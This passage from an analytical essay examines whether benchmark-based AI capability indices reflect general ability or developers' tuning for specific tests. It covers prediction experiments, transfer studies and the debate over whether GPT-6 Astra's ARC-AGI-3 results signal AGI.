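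Epoch AI distinguishes between a "deep" world and a "contingent" one. In a deep world, one ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, and raising it improves performance on all of them. In a contingent world, every skill takes separate work, and developers do that work for all of them because customers want them all. Benchmark scores look nearly the same in both worlds. Testing models on a skill that no developer had worked on would distinguish the two, because a new model would outperform its predecessor only in the deep world.

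The existence of Claudiness is some evidence for a contingent world. Anthropic concentrated on coding and computer use, and at the time its models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics, but in 2026 Claude Fable 5 scored 90.2% on FrontierMath Tier 4. Anthropic may have trained its models harder on mathematics, or skill from other fields may have carried over. Outsiders cannot tell which, because they do not know how much mathematics Anthropic added to their training.

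Epoch AI acknowledges that its index can overestimate models whose developers tune for benchmarks, and sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models do this more aggressively. Better statistics can correct only part of the problem. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that a latent factor model can separate capability from errors peculiar to one benchmark, such as unusual instructions, while principal component analysis mixes them. But if a company tunes for every benchmark, the effect appears in all the scores, and neither method can distinguish it from general capability.

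Private benchmarks offer some protection against task-specific tuning, because other companies cannot tune their models for tests they have never seen. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a page of notes on the index, Anthropic has an internal version with about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them its own. Anthropic could still tune its models for these benchmarks, so its version is more trustworthy for other companies' models than for Anthropic's.

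The index is still useful even in a contingent world, because a model with a high value can do most of what the benchmarks test, and that is all many users want. The objection matters when someone uses the index to predict how a model will handle work that no developer has prepared it for.

### Predicting scores in advance

A measure of general capability should predict results that were not used to build it. Ho and colleagues tested this with METR's time horizons, which estimate how long a task a model can complete half the time. They fitted a line to about 60% of the models that had both an index score and a time horizon, then used it to predict the time horizons of the rest. The index explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with 75% for GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions, and a median of 62% for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data.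 The time horizons were not among the 38 benchmarks used to build the index, so this is evidence that the index captures more than performance on those benchmarks. But METR's tasks mostly involve software, which AI developers work on intensively, and both measures rise with release date.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos predicted the benchmark scores of 27 models released in the months after DeepSeek-R1, up to GPT-5.1. For each model, they used only the scores of older models and a few of the new model's own. The median error was 9.2 points with one known score, 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten.

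These errors look smaller than they were, because the calculation counts the known scores as perfect predictions. For a model with 25 scores, ten of them known, the median of all 25 errors is the third-smallest of the 15 errors on predicted scores. A separate experiment without this flaw hid half of each model's scores and had a median error of 4.6 points. Among pairs of models whose true scores differed by at least 5 points, the predictions put 92% in the right order.

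This accuracy is impressive, but the benchmarks already existed when the new models came out, and a company that tunes every model for the same benchmarks will have predictable scores. A better test would use a benchmark released after the model. The index cannot predict the scores on such a benchmark, because its difficulty is unknown, but it can predict how the models will rank. If models with a high index value also did best on many new and varied benchmarks, tuning for specific tests could hardly be the reason.

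Researchers can do something similar with new items for an old type of task. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) grouped the items of two benchmarks by date and tested GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna on them. On newer items, both models did worse at predicting citations in scientific papers and better at answering questions about the news. In every case, the score from the most recent year was the best single predictor of the next year's score. An average over many years can therefore misrepresent how a model will do on future items, even if the model doesn't change.

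How researchers write the new items also matters. *Test of Time* (2025) compared questions from scientific papers published before and after the models' training data ended. Scores did not drop on the newer papers when a language model had turned the papers into multi-step problems. But most models did visibly worse on newer material when they had to fill in words left out of sentences from the same kind of source. Memory of a paper apparently helps a model fill in a missing word, but not solve a rewritten problem. The multi-step results suggest that skill at these problems carries over to new papers, although the type of problem stayed the same.

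### Gains on tasks that nobody tuned for

A training experiment can test transfer more directly. Researchers train one copy of a model on a certain type of task, then compare it with an unchanged copy on that type and several others. The gain is narrow if the trained copy improves only on the type it was trained on, and more general if it also improves on the others.

Singh and colleagues used nearly this design in a 2025 experiment with Chatbot Arena data. Their small model got much better at similar prompts but no better at academic questions, so the gain was narrow on these two tests. Training a larger model to reason could have a different effect.

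The progress of reasoning models in 2025 looked more like broad transfer. Chollet and colleagues note that these models reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, solved every problem at a leading programming contest, and improved on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. But developers can generate endless practice problems with checkable answers in all three fields. The evidence for transfer would be stronger if a developer had deliberately left one of these fields out of training and then reported how much the model improved in it. No company has published such a result for a frontier model.

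Outsiders can still look for an unusual task that models are unlikely to have been trained on. Epoch AI proposes checking whether scores on an uncontaminated benchmark of this kind rise with the general factor, but mentions two difficulties. Training data is secret, so nobody outside the companies knows which tasks are unusual for a model. Benchmarks that the best models fail also attract more attention than those they do well on, so the well-known examples may make transfer look rarer than it is.

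ARC-AGI-3 came close to such a test when it appeared in March 2026. Untrained people could solve every game, but the early model scores were below 1%. The low scorers included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, the two highest-ranked models on Zeng and Papailiopoulos' general factor. Ability on existing benchmarks therefore carried over poorly to these games, at least in the official harness of the time, which discarded much of what a model had worked out.

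By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% in the foundation's minimal harness. This rise is harder to interpret than the low scores in March because OpenAI had had half a year to study the format and 25 public games. The improvement could reflect better general reasoning, practice on similar games or both. Results on a new type of task are easiest to interpret for models that were finished before the task became public.

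### Does beating ARC-AGI-3 mean AGI?

GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own memory features. Bauschard (2026) reports in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the launch that it was not unreasonable to believe the AGI era had begun, and ended with "Welcome to the AGI era". Bauschard, whose own verdict was "proto-AGI", points out that this is a claim about how people may later see the moment, and that OpenAI did not say it had measured AGI.

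ARC Prize said when it released the benchmark that saturation would not be "proof of achieving AGI", and it repeated this after GPT-6 Astra's result. The benchmark's games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, whereas the real world is more complex and open-ended. ARC Prize still regards the result as a major milestone and meaningful progress towards generalisation.

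There is still a fairly strong case for reading more into the result. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper says an AI beats the benchmark when it needs no more actions than people in games it is seeing for the first time. In its maximum-effort run, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than people on 96% of the levels. ARC Prize had expected even an AI able to finish the games to need many more actions than people, but it found that frontier models usually play about as efficiently as people once they understand a game. According to Pixel Magazine, Chollet said progress was twice as fast as he had predicted and brought forward his forecast for AGI.

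But the number of actions measures only part of learning efficiency. It leaves out the computing a model does between moves and everything it learned before the game, including any practice on similar games. The maximum-effort run cost $17,332 for 55 games, or about $315 per game. ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed. The comparison is rough because most of that money was for the testers' time, but it shows that a system can use few actions and still cost a lot to run.

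Specialised systems can also do well on these games. Faisal reports that the team Tufa Labs won the 2026 ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%, using a system that runs offline. This beat GPT-6 Astra's score in the minimal harness, though on different hidden games and with software built for the contest. Few people would call the winning system AGI. A high ARC-AGI-3 score is therefore not enough by itself to show that a system is AGI, and the argument that GPT-6 Astra qualifies has to rest on what else it can do.

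Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of claims about AGI, makes a similar point in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026). He was impressed that the model builds symbolic descriptions of the games, an approach he has long advocated, but he thinks the key question is how robust this ability is. He expects the model to fail often on open-ended real-world tasks and to do better where a program can check the answer.

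OpenAI defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work, which the puzzle games in ARC-AGI-3 do not test, so even a perfect score would not show whether a model meets that definition. In October 2026, EconoTimes noted that OpenAI had reported no result for the model on GDPval, its benchmark of professional tasks.

The disagreement is partly about what a benchmark can prove. A model does not meet ARC Prize's definition of AGI if it cannot do a task that untrained people can, but succeeding at the task removes only that objection. ARC Prize designs each version of its benchmark to measure the remaining gap between people and AI, and replaces it when the gap closes. This approach makes a testable claim, although critics could complain that it keeps changing the standard. A gap remains as long as ARC Prize can find new kinds of task that ordinary people learn quickly and the best models do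 not. If repeated attempts to find such tasks fail, that will be much better evidence of AGI than a full score on any one version.

ARC Prize is now considering how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI. Few untrained people could do either, so the human baseline would have to come from experts. A low score would then no longer show that a model lacks an ability most people have.
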